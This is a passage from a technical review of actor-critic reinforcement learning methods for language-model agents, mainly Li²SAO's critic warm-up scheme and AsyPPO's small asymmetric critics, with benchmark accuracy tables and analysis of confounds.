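Several other differences from earlier work could favour token-level values. The agent could write up to 128,000 tokens over at most 50 turns, and a single weight per response becomes noisier as responses get longer. The actor was at least four times larger than those in the papers where turn-level values did better, although only a tenth of its parameters are active at once. A pretrained critic may also be accurate enough within a response to make finer credit assignment worthwhile. Hou and colleagues did not test these explanations separately or compare the two kinds of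 value on the coding task, where a rollout can last 300 turns.

### Li²SAO: starting without a pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, rebuilt the method without value pretraining and tested it. In their version, LiSAO, the critic starts as a copy of the actor with a new output layer and trains alone for ten steps before the actor's first update.

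Training the critic for ten steps before the actor began to learn was not enough. At that point, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single-response mathematics and −5 on mathematics with Python. It reached zero, the level of a constant prediction, after about 30 steps on the first task and 36 on the second. On the Python task, it then rose from about 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200.

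After 100 steps, LiSAO trailed GRPO by 9.9 percentage points on single-response problems and by 6.0 points when the agent could use Python. By step 500, it was 1.7 points behind on single responses but 1.4 points ahead with Python. This fits the expectation that a critic is more useful over several turns. However, a bad start cannot fully explain the gap on single responses, because LiSAO fell behind there after about step 50, when its explained variance was already positive.

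Li²SAO starts with eight rollouts of each task and updates the actor with GRPO's group-relative advantage until the critic is ready. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each rollout's reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts at the shirt request succeeds, the targets are +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Learning only how difficult a request is therefore doesn't help the critic predict these targets. The critics in *VinePPO* commonly had the weakness of learning only difficulty.

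To sharpen this target, responses that begin with the same words train the critic only from the point where they diverge, because the shared part doesn't indicate which one will succeed. A ranking loss also pushes the value at the end of each success above the value at the end of each failure.

The trainer checks how well the critic predicts these centred rewards (explained variance) and how often it ranks a success above a failure (ranking accuracy). Once the smoothed values of both have met their thresholds of 0.2 and 65% for ten consecutive steps, training switches permanently to one rollout per task and token-level GAE. In the main runs, this happened at steps 142 and 137.

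Both checks use only the value at the last token, so they show whether the critic can recognize a good finished rollout, not whether its values are accurate partway through. After the switch, the critic must also predict the full reward, including the difficulty its earlier targets left out.

The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026:

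| Accuracy (%) | Single response, step 100 | Single response, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

At step 100, Li²SAO's actor was still using GRPO's advantage, so the critic cannot explain any of its early lead over GRPO, which was 7.4 points on single responses. That lead must come from the clipping, another detail of the setup, or chance. Li²SAO used SAO's clipping, while the GRPO baseline used a version of PPO's. This difference was still present at step 500, so the final lead of 2.8 to 3.4 points does not isolate the critic's effect.

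Comparing Li²SAO with LiSAO is cleaner because both use the same clipping and critic architecture. Li²SAO led by 6.8 to 17.3 points at step 100, which shows that group averages can protect the actor while the critic is unreliable. With Python, the lead shrank to 1.4 points by step 500, so the better start mainly saved time in that task.

Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models, one general and one specialized for coding, to repair software. With the general model, Li²SAO solved 27.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, LiSAO solved 25.4%, and GSPO, the best critic-free method, solved 25.8%. With the coding model, they solved 54.2%, 53.2% and 53.6%, respectively. Li²SAO's lead over GSPO is therefore seven tasks out of 500 with the general model and three with the coding model.

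Training a critic took less time than waiting for GRPO's groups to finish. On eight GPUs, 500 steps of the Python task took 33.1 hours with Li²SAO, which trains a critic, and 39.6 hours with GRPO in its faster configuration.

### Smaller critics

Other work uses smaller critics. VETTA's two-block critic showed that a small part of the actor's original network can be enough for simple text environments. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested small critics on mathematics, where the actor writes a single long response.

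A critic with 0.6 billion parameters could train an actor with 8 billion, but the actor performed worse than one trained with a full-size critic. Adding a second small critic and averaging the two predictions barely helped. Both critics came from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so they made nearly the same errors.

AsyPPO trains its two critics on different data. If the actor writes eight responses to a problem, each critic trains on a different four. Both critics therefore train on every problem but learn from different outcomes, so averaging their predictions can cancel some of their errors. ArCHer instead uses the lower of its two critics' values.

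AsyPPO also drops the advantages of the tokens on which its critics agree most, on the theory that the actor has little left to learn there. When the trainer reused each batch heavily, dropping the 20% of tokens with the closest agreement raised accuracy by about six points. But the critics can agree and still be wrong, since two copies of one model can share the same mistake.

The full method improved on PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter actor and by about 3% with 8- and 14-billion-parameter actors. These gains include the effect of dropping tokens, so they do not come only from better value estimates. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics were enough for the largest actor. Compared with a full-size critic, they reduced peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per training step.

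The way AsyPPO divides data requires several responses to each problem, so it would need changes to work with SAO's single rollouts. SAPO uses a different method to limit the resources needed for training. Bai and colleagues describe an actor and critic that share one network and train on one rollout per task.
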